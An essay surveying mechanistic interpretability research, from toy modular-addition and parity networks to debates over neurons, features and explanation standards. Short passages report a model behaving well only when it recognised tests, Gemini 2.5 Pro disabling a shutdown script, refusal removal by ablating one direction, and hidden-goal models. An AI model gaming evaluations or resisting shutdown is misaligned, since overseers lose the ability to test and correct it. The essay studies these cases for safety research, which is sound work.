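$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

An ordinary transformer can use its attention heads to multiply. Zhong and colleagues also trained a version with fixed attention, and it learned the Pizza algorithm, which averages the two points instead:

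$$\tfrac12\,(\cos\alpha+\cos\beta,\ \sin\alpha+\sin\beta) = \cos\tfrac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\,\left(\cos\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\right)$$

In a Pizza network, the average of the two numbers' positions on the circle lies on the line at the halfway angle, and the network can compute the sum from that with an absolute-value step. But if the two numbers are almost opposite each other, their average is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. The Clock doesn't have this weakness, so an account of a Clock network, applied to a Pizza network, would be wrong about which sums are difficult for it. Some networks ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel and combined their outputs, which presumably helps with these pairs.

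Recurrent networks with perfect accuracy can also differ in mechanism. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 such networks, each with six hidden units, to output the running parity of six bits, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers used interchange interventions to find which units carry the parity. For example, a network might read 110, which has an even number of 1s, and in a separate run read 100, which has an odd number. We then paste some units' activations from the second run into the first, and the network reads the remaining bits, 010. It would normally output "odd", since 110010 contains three 1s. If the pasted units carry the parity, it should output "even" instead.

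He and colleagues tried this with every set of units on all 512 combinations of three-bit strings. They defined circuit size as the number of units in the smallest set for which the swap works more than 90% of the time. The circuit size was 2 in ten networks, 3 in nineteen and 4 in one.

These results show that accuracy doesn't determine the circuit, but they are weaker evidence of different algorithms than the Clock and the Pizza are. Circuit size jumps whenever a set of units crosses the threshold, so two nearly identical networks can have different circuit sizes if their best pairs of units work 89% and 91% of the time. In one network, the size fell from 4 to 3 between two saved versions during training. The 30 networks may all follow the same algorithm, flipping a stored bit on reading a 1, and differ only in how many units they spread the bit over.

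In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks: remembering bits, comparing two values across a delay, producing sine waves, and tracking position from movements. Among networks that had reached the same low error, they measured how much the networks differed in their weights, in how their hidden states changed over time, and in their behavior on sequences twice as long as those in training.

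On harder versions of a task, the networks' hidden states changed in more similar ways and their behaviour on long sequences was more similar, but their weights differed more. This supports Boone and Piccinini's view, because it means that networks can share features worth describing that a description of their exact weights would obscure. Larger networks were more alike in all three respects, as were networks trained with a penalty that favoured sparse or otherwise simple weights.

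However, networks with similar dynamics didn't always behave similarly. When Huang and Rajan made training change the networks' internal representations more, the hidden states changed in more similar ways over time, but the networks' responses to sequences longer than those in training varied more. They suspect the networks overfitted the training task. An account that holds for fifty networks on sequences of the training length may therefore hold for only some of them on longer ones.

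### A recurrent network and its feed-forward twin

He and colleagues prove that every recurrent network has a feed-forward counterpart with the same relation between input and output at any delay the experimenter chooses. Unrolling the recurrent network produces a counterpart that performs the same computation, but other counterparts can work quite differently inside.

Their example is a recurrent network of four units, each of which computes the parity of the other three at every step. The experimenter sets unit 1 and reads it again two steps later. If the units start at $x_1$ to $x_4$ and make no errors, then after one step units 2, 3 and 4 hold the parities of

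$$x_1+x_3+x_4, \qquad x_1+x_2+x_4, \qquad x_1+x_2+x_3.$$

At the next step, unit 1 takes the parity of all three values. Together they contain $x_1$ three times and each of the other bits twice, so the other bits cancel and unit 1 gets its original bit back. The twin, a chain in which unit 2 copies unit 1 and unit 3 then copies unit 2, also returns the original bit after two steps.

The units do make errors, and even these match. If a unit is right with probability $p$, let its fidelity be $2p-1$. When independent errors combine, the fidelities multiply. The recurrent units are right with probabilities 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85, so the fidelity of the whole is

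$$0.56 \times 0.60 \times 0.66 \times 0.70 \approx 0.155.$$

Each copying step in the chain is right with probability 0.697 and wrong with probability 0.303, a difference of 0.394. Over two steps the difference is $0.394^2 \approx 0.155$, so the chain returns the original bit about 57.8% of the time. The other system returns it equally often, so no number of trials of this kind will distinguish the two.

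The twins are easy to distinguish by recording their interior units. After one step, unit 2 depends on three units in the recurrent network but only on unit 1 in the chain. He and colleagues calculate that recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four gives the same odds after about four trials. They also point out that each equivalence they constructed holds only for a particular delay or recording and fails under some other measurement. Twins are therefore only a minor problem for researchers who can record every activation, though they are a serious one for anyone who judges a network by its behaviour alone.

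### Comparing two networks without explaining either

Once we have explained a small network, we'd like to know whether the same account fits a larger one. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to check whether two networks share an account without having an account of either. They consider two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

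Nobody can list every implementation, so they make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit for the task, which should leave the mechanism unchanged. In each round they ask whether two variants of the first network resemble each other at least as closely as one of them resembles a variant of the second. They then ask the same question with the networks' roles reversed. Resemblance here means how well a linear transformation turns one network's activations into the other's. If $s$ is the number of "yes" answers after $n$ rounds, the score, which they call congruity, is

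$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

When the networks work differently, nearly every answer is "yes", $s/n$ is close to 2, and the score is close to 0. When the activations don't distinguish the networks, about half the answers are "yes" and the score is close to 1.

They tested this on transformers whose algorithms they had written. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting algorithms and only 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also seems to reflect how different two algorithms are.

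On the Mary and John task, the average was 0.73 within the Pythia family of language models, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. Those studies also found that larger Pythia models use more components for the same algorithm, which is another reason not to treat the parity networks' different circuit sizes as strong evidence that their algorithms differ.

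To make variants with this method, you have to know which components lie outside the circuit, and Sun and Toneva took that information from the earlier studies. If a published circuit leaves out something important, the variants may no longer share the original's mechanism. A high score also doesn't show what the shared account is.

### Several accounts of one network

Researchers can start from an algorithm and look for it in a network, or start from a circuit and work out what it computes. Sun and Toneva report that, according to Méloux and colleagues (2025), neither approach gives a unique answer, because one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits.

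Two different circuits can explain the same behaviour in the toy model from the previous section, where part B makes up the shortfall when part A adds too little. A circuit with only A scores 4, the same as the whole model. A circuit with only B also scores 4, because neutralising A activates B. The two circuits share no parts, and both are perfectly faithful. Wang and colleagues' completeness test rejects both and accepts the circuit containing A and B, so in this case a stricter test removes the ambiguity.

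Sometimes two accounts survive every test because they are translations of each other. In ARC's 432-parameter network, unit 2 holds the largest input as of one step earlier, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest input raised it. We could instead describe two quantities, "old maximum" (unit 2) and "new maximum" (the sum of the two units). The update rule is then just

$$\text{old} \leftarrow \text{new}, \qquad \text{new} \leftarrow \max(\text{new},\, x).$$

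You can convert either description into the other at any step, so no experiment could favour one over the other. The description in terms of maxima is much easier to understand, while the one in terms of units is closer to what the program literally does. I don't think we need to choose between them.

Accounts that contradict each other are more troubling. Researchers often test an algorithm by asking whether it is a causal abstraction of the network. It is one if we can match its variables to the network's states so that changing a variable has the same effect as making the matching change in the network. He and colleagues cite work by Sutter and colleagues (2025) showing that this standard can be too permissive when there is no restriction on how we match variables to states.

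Suppose a network's first layer only copies two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a later layer computes their parity $p$, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Under a false account, the first layer already computes $p$. We can make this account pass by matching states to variables as follows.

| State of the first layer $(x_1, x_2)$ | Matching variables $(p, x_2)$ |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
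| (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

To change $p$ from 1 to 0 when the state is (1, 0), we look up the state that matches $p = 0$ and $x_2 = 0$, which is (0, 0). The later layer then outputs 0, as the account predicts. Every other swap also gives the predicted output, so the account gets a perfect score, but only because our table computed the parity for the network.

If we allowed only linear matchings, the account would fail, because no weighted sum of the two bits gives 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1) and 1 for the other two states. But a network might store a quantity in a nonlinear form, and we would then reject a true account. A better remedy, based on ARC's surprise accounting, is to count the matching as part of the explanation. A table with four rows is short, but one for a realistic hidden state would be far longer than the network's weights. This wouldn't rule out the false account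 above, because its table is short, so it would still be worth checking whether the parity is already present in a form that the later layer uses.

### How much evidence a claim needs

He and colleagues approach the problem from the other side. They take a particular claim about a mechanism and ask whether any finite experiment could establish it, and how many trials that would take. The answer depends on what they call the information distance:

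$$D^*(\theta) = \max_{w}\ \inf_{\theta'}\ \sum_a w_a\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P_\theta^a \,\|\, P_{\theta'}^a\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the actual mechanism and $\theta'$ ranges over all the mechanisms that would make the claim false. Each $a$ is a kind of trial we can run, $w_a$ is the share of trials that are of that kind, and $P_\theta^a$ gives the probabilities of its results under $\theta$. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average evidence that one such trial gives for $\theta$ over $\theta'$. So $D^*$ is the average evidence per trial against the false alternative that is hardest to rule out, when we divide our trials among the kinds as well as possible.

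If $D^*$ is zero, no amount of data can establish the claim. This was true of the recurrent network and its twin as long as we recorded only the output at the chosen delay. $D^*$ can also be zero when some units aren't recorded. In one of He and colleagues' five-unit networks, recordings of three units depend on the other two only through the product of their fidelities. Fidelities of 0.8 and 0.4 would give the same data as 0.64 and 0.5 however long we recorded, but setting one of the unrecorded units ourselves would tell them apart. Neuroscientists often can't record every unit, but someone with a copy of a trained network can, and can usually make $D^*$ positive by choosing a better experiment.

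When $D^*$ is positive, any method that is sure to establish the claim, with a probability of at most $\alpha$ of asserting it if it is false, needs on average at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. He and colleagues also prove that an experimenter who knows nothing about the mechanism beforehand can get down to this number as $\alpha$ approaches zero.

For example, suppose we claim that swapping a certain set of units works more than 90% of the time, and the true figure is 94%. The false alternative that is hardest to rule out is a success rate of exactly 90%. The evidence per trial is

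$$0.94 \ln\frac{0.94}{0.90} + 0.06 \ln\frac{0.06}{0.10} \approx 0.0102.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\ln 20$ is about 3.0, so we need at least 293 trials. If the true figure is 92%, we need about 1,260. Halving the distance to the threshold roughly quadruples the number of trials needed.

We usually don't know in advance which set of units to test. The claim that a parity network has a circuit of at most three units covers 42 possible sets, counting the empty one, and is true if any one of them works. One valid method multiplies the evidence about all 42, so it uses trials to estimate success rates that the claim doesn't depend on. He et al. average the evidence instead. If one set reaches odds of 840 to 1 and the others contribute nothing, the average is 20 to 1, which is enough. Because the odds multiply from trial to trial, reaching 840 takes only about 2.2 times as many trials as reaching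 20.

The table gives the median number of interventions that each method needed in one of the recurrent networks.

| Success rate of the best set | Theoretical minimum | Testing only the claim | Estimating all 42 sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 293 | 1,280 | 5,840 |
| 92% | 1,260 | 5,810 | 33,600 |
| 91% | 5,230 | 22,500 | 165,000 |

This is encouraging for partial accounts, because we can establish a definite fact about a mechanism without first describing the rest of it, and with far less work than a full description would take.

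The reported size of a circuit doesn't indicate how many interventions are needed to establish it. For the Mary and John task, He and colleagues swapped the outputs of attention heads at the last token. GPT-2 small needs three heads, and the best three work 90.5% of the time. Because that is so close to the 90% threshold, confirming it took a median of 93,916 interventions. In another model with the same architecture, two heads work 97.5% of the time, and 391 interventions were enough. Less rigorous methods are unreliable near the threshold. If you test every candidate set on 100 prompts and accept the claim when any set scores above 90%, you will accept claims that are false by half a percentage point 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, this still happens 16% of the time.

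### Claims that hold up in language models

He and colleagues then tried their method on seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were the Mary and John task, recalling the capital of a country, and answering multiple-choice questions. For each model and task, they searched for small sets of heads that carry the answer and ran a pilot study. Before the real test, they registered their claims, such as "at most three heads are enough at a threshold of 90%", and the number of interventions they expected to need. Of the 223 claims they tested, 220 held up, each after 32 to about 45,000 interventions. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89% of them.

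The researchers had chosen the claims because the pilot suggested they were true, so it isn't surprising that most of them held up. The accurate cost predictions are more impressive, because they let researchers plan a test of a mechanism much like a clinical trial.

Showing that no smaller set of heads is enough takes more computation, because every smaller set has to be ruled out. Testing each of a model's heads on its own took about 1,000 interventions, and testing every pair took 100,000 to 300,000. The exact size of the smallest sufficient set could be established in six of the 16 combinations of model and task. Recalling capitals takes exactly two heads in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and exactly three in the versions with 0.5 and 3 billion, although all three models are almost perfectly accurate.

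He and colleagues also tested the safety claim that models stop refusing harmful requests when one direction is removed from their activations. In the five models that refused most often, 120 to 200 trials were enough to establish the claim. Removing the direction reduced refusals from 65–91% of harmful requests to at most 1.4%.

These claims are much narrower than a full account. The circuits have two or three heads, compared with 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit, because swapping outputs at the last token finds the heads that deliver the answer but misses those that detect the repeated name earlier in the sentence. The answer to this narrow question does seem to be unique, since in each of the six GPT-2 models that He and colleagues examined exhaustively, only one set of the smallest size passed among the 14 most influential heads. But two researchers could agree on that set and still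 disagree about what its heads compute.

### Neurons, features or weights

So far the parts have been units or attention heads, and this choice affects the results. Suppose a recurrent network stores parity along a single direction spread evenly over three units. Its circuit has size 3 if we count units and size 1 if we count directions. He and colleagues counted only units in the parity networks, so we don't know how many of the differences between those networks would remain if we counted directions instead.

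Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one correct division into parts, and they give sparse autoencoders as an example. Researchers train these separate networks to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. The researcher chooses the dictionary's size, and with a larger one, a single feature often splits into several more specific ones. This would be a problem if there were one correct list of features, but Williams and colleagues compare it to the nested mechanisms of biology, where no level is more real than the others.

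Researchers turned to features largely because single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread the evidence for superposition. The most famous case was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded both to cats and to the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape they share.

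Cammarata also examined a language model with 32 billion parameters, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Functions that seem unrelated often developed from one another. For instance, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

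Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. They describe a neuron that adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs suggest two unrelated functions, but its output shows only one. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a model usually spreads a fact over many neurons, but these generally represent concepts related to the fact.

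In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions of neurons are good enough to make predictions. They gave a language model short descriptions of another model's neurons, and it could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When they replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description, they recovered 73% of the performance that could be recovered after ablating the neuron. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

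These results count strongly against the view that neurons are hopeless as parts. There is also a mathematical reason to take neurons seriously, since the function $f$ acts on each unit separately. Suppose two units receive 3 and −1. Applying $f$ gives 3 and 0, whose sum and difference are both 3. If we had instead described the units by their sum and difference, 2 and 4, applying $f$ would have changed neither number. The network's rule is simple only when we write it in terms of units. This is a bit like Darden's reason for stopping at the bases in DNA, which is that the parts at that level have the properties the mechanism depends on.

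But the results don't show that neurons are the only right parts, or that every account should stop there. The two running maxima in ARC's network made its behaviour easier to follow than the units did, even though both units have clear roles. Cammarata says the 90% figure varies with how weak an activation we count and what we regard as "one thing". Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 at sizes across a 300-fold range, and found that a small version might have one neuron for cars where a large one has several for particular kinds of car. This looks a lot like feature splitting, except that the size of the network, rather than the size of the researcher's dictionary, determines how finely features are divided.

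Knowing what each neuron does also leaves open how they work together, and a single prediction can depend on many thousands of them. Tigges and colleagues could switch off the weakest 92.2% of the neurons they tested at each step, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in error in 23 models and counted how many neurons each needed. Within each of the four families of standard (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

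That may be why experts disagree sharply about how much anyone understands. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of ARC thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% don't necessarily conflict. ARC's researchers could say what several units in the 432-parameter network do, but still counted the network as only partly explained because they couldn't derive its accuracy.

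Researchers can also explain a network in terms of pieces of its weights, by splitting a table of weights into simpler tables that each do one job. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, predicts that researchers will use different tools for different parts of a network. Balsam expects them to split up weights to study attention, and to use features that span several dimensions to study the activations passed between layers. Balsam considers the layers that contain neurons fairly tractable already.

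This is close to the view of Williams and colleagues, who would judge a choice of parts by how useful it is. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested how useful single neurons are. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as methods that need training. They were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they needed no labels and did better than keyword search.

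## When a partial account is good enough for its use

Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by what people can do with them, such as steering a model or detecting harmful text. Interpretability researchers disagree about whether to judge all their work this way. Some want to understand networks almost completely, while others accept partial accounts if they prove useful. Sceptics doubt that large networks have mechanistic accounts that anyone could follow.

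### Useful results or full understanding

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks. The team now picks problems that are relevant to the safety of advanced AI and measures progress with proxy tasks, which are tests on current models that stand in for problems with future ones.

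Its main example is Anthropic's audit of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well whenever it did. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that stood for being tested. When they subtracted this direction, the rate rose to roughly 8%. They understood very little about how the model recognised a test, but they had repaired the audit. (The team mentions a rival explanation, which is that the direction also contained concepts related to misalignment, so that subtracting it caused the bad behaviour instead of uncovering it. They think this unlikely.)

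Google DeepMind's researchers also doubt that anyone will reverse-engineer a large model soon. Rebuilding a model's activations from lists of features still leaves a substantial error. When researchers ablate one component, others compensate, which makes the results harder to interpret. Current systems also sample their text, call tools and run for many turns, which makes the process longer and more complicated. The researchers think a network has some legible structure that drives most of what it does, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. They are willing to ignore these heuristics, or to put a limit on their effects, without explaining them.

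Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares experiments on a model's behaviour to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each experiment yields a little information, and the overall picture can be misleading. Programmers who switch to a proper debugger often discover at once that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao also argues that future systems will probably differ a lot from current ones, and that if we know why a safety method works, we have a better idea of which changes would break it.

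As evidence of progress, Gao cites circuits in language models that OpenAI trained to have few connections. In these models, half a dozen attention channels and neurons can explain a behaviour about as complex as the Mary and John task. The GPT-2 circuit for that task has 1,664 attention channels (26 heads with 64 each). The new circuits also passed a slightly stricter test, in which the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over the whole training text. But these are new models built to be easy to interpret, and Gao is only guessing that the technique will extend to existing ones. Gao also admits that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests anyone has thought of.

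A commenter on Gao's post objected that full understanding is unattainable because no person can hold all the detail in a large model. Even a perfect answer to a single question would need an argument that nothing elsewhere in the model makes the answer wrong. If researchers settle for answers that are more reliable than the alternatives, the commenter saw little reason to call this ambitious rather than pragmatic. Another commenter replied that the difference matters when developers keep choosing models that pass some detector, because this will favor models that evade it, and a deeper account may be harder to evade. This is a good reason to want more understanding than a single task requires, even if full understanding is unattainable.

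The dispute continued in 2026 with *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, which argues that the pragmatic approach makes interpretability compete with easier methods that never look inside a model, so research survives if it beats those methods, whether or not it produced understanding. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had made the related point that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Google DeepMind's team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, and also points out that a proxy task can test understanding directly. In one study, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and then asked other teams to find it.

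Neel Somani argues in *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* (January 2026) that the two sides can't settle their disagreement because they haven't agreed on what would count as success. Somani proposes treating a model like faulty software. Researchers should first find the mechanism responsible for a failure, then change it without damaging anything else, and finally prove that the change works on every input in a limited range. Each step requires more understanding than the one before. This framing seems better because it ties how much understanding researchers need to what they want to do with it.

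### Whether large networks are too complex to explain

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make the sceptical case in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by following every molecule. Psychologists, similarly, do not explain a decision neuron by neuron. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, but people want an explanation they can keep in mind, which might be a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, so the model would have to be compressed by a factor of around a billion. They argue that if this were possible, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model in the first place.

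Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite disappointing results. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding which parts of a 70-billion-parameter model carried out one task, and those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather work from the top down, by finding and controlling patterns of activity spread over many neurons.

The argument about compression works better against a single short explanation of everything a model does than against an account of one behaviour. We can describe in a paragraph how GPT-2 picks "Mary" without implying that all of GPT-2 could be compressed into a paragraph, because the rest of the model does other things. An account can also refer to the weights without repeating them. Interpretability has had practical returns, although Hendrycks and Hiscott call them "roughly nonexistent". *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability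 research* lists several, including a record-setting image classifier in 2013 and better designs for state space models, a type of language model. These examples are about building better networks, though, and Hendrycks and Hiscott are mainly concerned with safety.

The sceptics' more serious objection is that compression loses the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and where accidents often happen. Google DeepMind describes networks in a very similar way, as legible structure with a long, messy tail. The pragmatists and the sceptics seem to agree on roughly what large networks are like, but disagree about how much one can do with the legible part.

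People who look for mechanisms have to assume that there is something to find. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes this as the belief that guides the whole field. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's version, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, is the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise, meaning when they do well on unseen inputs. To generalise, a network has to pick up regularities in its training data. Anything with regularities can be described more briefly than by listing every observation, and a good explanation would use the same regularities.

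This makes it plausible that a shorter description exists, but not that a person could follow it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge this when they point out that a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand. They argue that the project is hopeless if the conjecture is false, which is a reason to hope it is true but not evidence for it. The conjecture also leaves out memorised answers and faulty rules of thumb. Even if it is true, it doesn't cover many of the edge cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott.

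### What makes one explanation better than another

Three teams have proposed explanations of how small networks learn group operations, which generalise modular addition. The second team argued that the first team's explanation was incomplete and proposed a different mechanism. The third found both explanations incomplete and gave a broader one that covers both. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use the conflict between the first two to show that the field needs criteria for choosing between explanations that each look valid.

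They require an explanation to be about the network itself, to refer to things that really exist in it, to give a step-by-step causal chain and to make predictions that could turn out false. They then collect "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science, which they regard as signs that an explanation is true. The ones they consider most important for choosing between explanations are simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. A fruitful explanation assigns a high probability to data that nobody had when they came up with it. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would improve the score

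$$\log P(\text{data}\mid E) - k(E),$$

where $E$ is the explanation and $k(E)$ is its complexity.

Suppose an explanation takes 30 bits to state and gives the observed outputs a probability of $2^{-50}$. Its score is −50 − 30 = −80. If an exception for one awkward input takes 15 bits to state and improves the fit by 5 bits, the score falls to −90, so the exception isn't worth adding. If another small edit takes 10 bits and improves the fit by 30, the score rises to −60, and the original explanation was not hard to vary. This score is almost the same as ARC's surprise accounting with the sign reversed, which adds the bits used by an explanation to the surprise that remains.

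Another virtue is co-explanation, the extent to which an account connects observations that would otherwise look separate. Suppose we ablate an attention head and test the model on two tasks. One account treats the tasks as unrelated and gives each a 50% chance of impaired performance, so the chance that both are impaired is 25%. Another account holds that both tasks depend on the same mechanism, so there is a 50% chance that both are impaired and a 50% chance that neither is. If both are impaired, the second account gave that outcome twice the probability, which counts as one bit of co-explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that circuit research does badly on this virtue because researchers usually study each circuit on its own.

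We can use these virtues to choose between two accounts, but not to decide when an account is good enough. A simple account that predicts a million ordinary outputs correctly would score extremely well even if it left out something the network does once in a billion inputs. Whether that omission matters depends on what we want the account for.

### Explanations that shorten a proof

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think compact proofs do especially well on many of these virtues. A compact proof uses an account of a network to guarantee a lower bound on its accuracy. Researchers write a program that calculates this bound from the network's weights and the account. They judge the account by how close the bound is to the true accuracy and how little computation the proof needs.

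For example, suppose a recurrent network reads ten digits from 0 to 9 and has to output the largest. If we know nothing about how it works, we can prove its exact accuracy by running it on all ten billion lists. Now suppose our account is that the hidden state depends only on the largest digit so far, and that the starting state is the one for 0. There are then ten possible states and ten possible next digits, so we check 100 steps, plus the output for each state. If they are all correct, we have proved that the network is right on every list.

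Suppose instead that one step fails, when the largest digit so far is 3 and the next digit is 7. We no longer know what the network does afterwards, so we have to count every list that contains this step as an error. The probability that 3 is the largest of the first $t$ digits is $0.4^t - 0.3^t$, and the next digit is 7 one time in ten. The step can occur only once in a list, so the affected share is

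$$0.1\sum_{t=1}^{9}\left(0.4^t - 0.3^t\right) \approx 0.024.$$

We have now proved an accuracy of at least 97.6%. The true figure may be higher, since a later 8 or 9 could correct the state. We could find out by running the network on the 238 million affected lists, but that would make the proof much longer.

Wherever we don't know how the network works, we therefore have to check more cases or accept a weaker guarantee, and we can measure both effects. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that in the work that developed the method, more faithful accounts gave tighter guarantees and shorter proofs. ARC's estimates have to meet a looser standard, because they only need to be close to the true accuracy and can be too high or too low.

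Nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models. A guarantee of 97.6% also applies only to the average, so the network could still fail on 2.4% of lists, including an important kind of list.

### What each use requires

People want accounts of networks for different reasons, and they can leave out much more for some than for others.

| Use | What the account has to establish | What it can leave out |
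|---|---|---|
| Changing a behaviour | That some intervention has the intended effect on the stated inputs | Most of how the network produces the behaviour |
| Predicting behaviour on new inputs | Which differences between inputs change the answer | Parts that make little difference on those inputs |
| Ruling out a hidden behaviour | That nothing in the network can produce it on any stated input | Only parts whose possible effect has a known limit |

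To change a behaviour, researchers need only one intervention that works, and they can test it directly. Sometimes they don't need to look inside the model. A Google DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning and found that the model was confused by instructions both to finish some maths problems and to allow the shutdown. When they told it that the shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

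An intervention that works in the laboratory may not work elsewhere. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering directions often work less well on tasks that differ slightly from the ones researchers used to find them. There is also no warning when a direction stops working. Someone who only wants to change a behaviour can leave most of the network unexplained, but they still need to check the change for side effects and state which inputs they tested it on.

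An account is less obviously useful for prediction. *The limited upside of interpretability* argues that the most efficient way to predict a complex agent's behavior is generally to run it in its actual environment. That is true for inputs we can run in advance, but an account is useful for inputs nobody has thought of trying. For example, if we know a network adds numbers with the Pizza algorithm, we can predict it will struggle when the two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle.

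We can't expect this from every method that uses a network's internals. Google DeepMind's researchers found that classifiers built from a model's features generally did no better on unfamiliar inputs than ordinary ones, though they had predicted otherwise. In a small pilot on a model with 2 billion parameters, *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* found that a classifier that reads activations fell to chance on unfamiliar inputs, while one that used the model's behaviour still worked well. A classifier that reads internals detects a pattern that accompanied the answer in its training data. Unlike the account of the Pizza algorithm, it gives us no reason to expect the pattern to continue elsewhere.

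Long runs make prediction even harder. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that can work on a problem for a long time, which also gives it more opportunities to do something unwanted. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that tests before deployment had missed, and OpenAI paused access to it. Even if a model has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong at each step, independently of the others, it has a 63% chance of going wrong at least once in 10,000 steps.

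### Ruling out a hidden behaviour

We can show that a network contains a certain mechanism by finding it, but showing that the mechanism is absent requires a claim about everything we haven't explained, because any part we overlooked could contain it.

Barez and colleagues give the example of a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and reports that it found no deception circuit. The circuit could be in the other 70%. Suppose we initially think there is a 10% chance that the model has such a circuit, that the circuit is equally likely to be anywhere, and that the team would recognise it if they came across it. After the search, the probability is still

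$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9} \approx 7.2\%.$$

If the team had covered 99%, the probability would have dropped to about 0.1%. Even that estimate is too low if training has encouraged the model to hide things where researchers don't look.

Testing the model's behaviour doesn't solve the problem either, because a model might misbehave only when it reads one particular eight-token phrase. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $4 \times 10^{37}$ such phrases, so random tests would almost certainly never find the right one. Looking inside the model can help. Barez and colleagues describe models that researchers trained to misbehave in a hidden way. Standard tests missed the behaviour, but researchers later detected it from the models' activations. A partial method can therefore find a hidden behaviour, but finding nothing with the same method doesn't show that a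 model is safe.

We can sometimes rule out a behaviour without explaining the whole network. Suppose a model does something harmful only when an internal score rises above 5, and the parts we have explained can add at most 2 to the score. If we can prove that all the other parts together add at most 2.5, even without knowing what they do, the score can't exceed 4.5, and the behaviour is impossible on the inputs our proof covers. But if the best limit we can prove for them is 4, the total might reach 6, and we can't rule out the behaviour.

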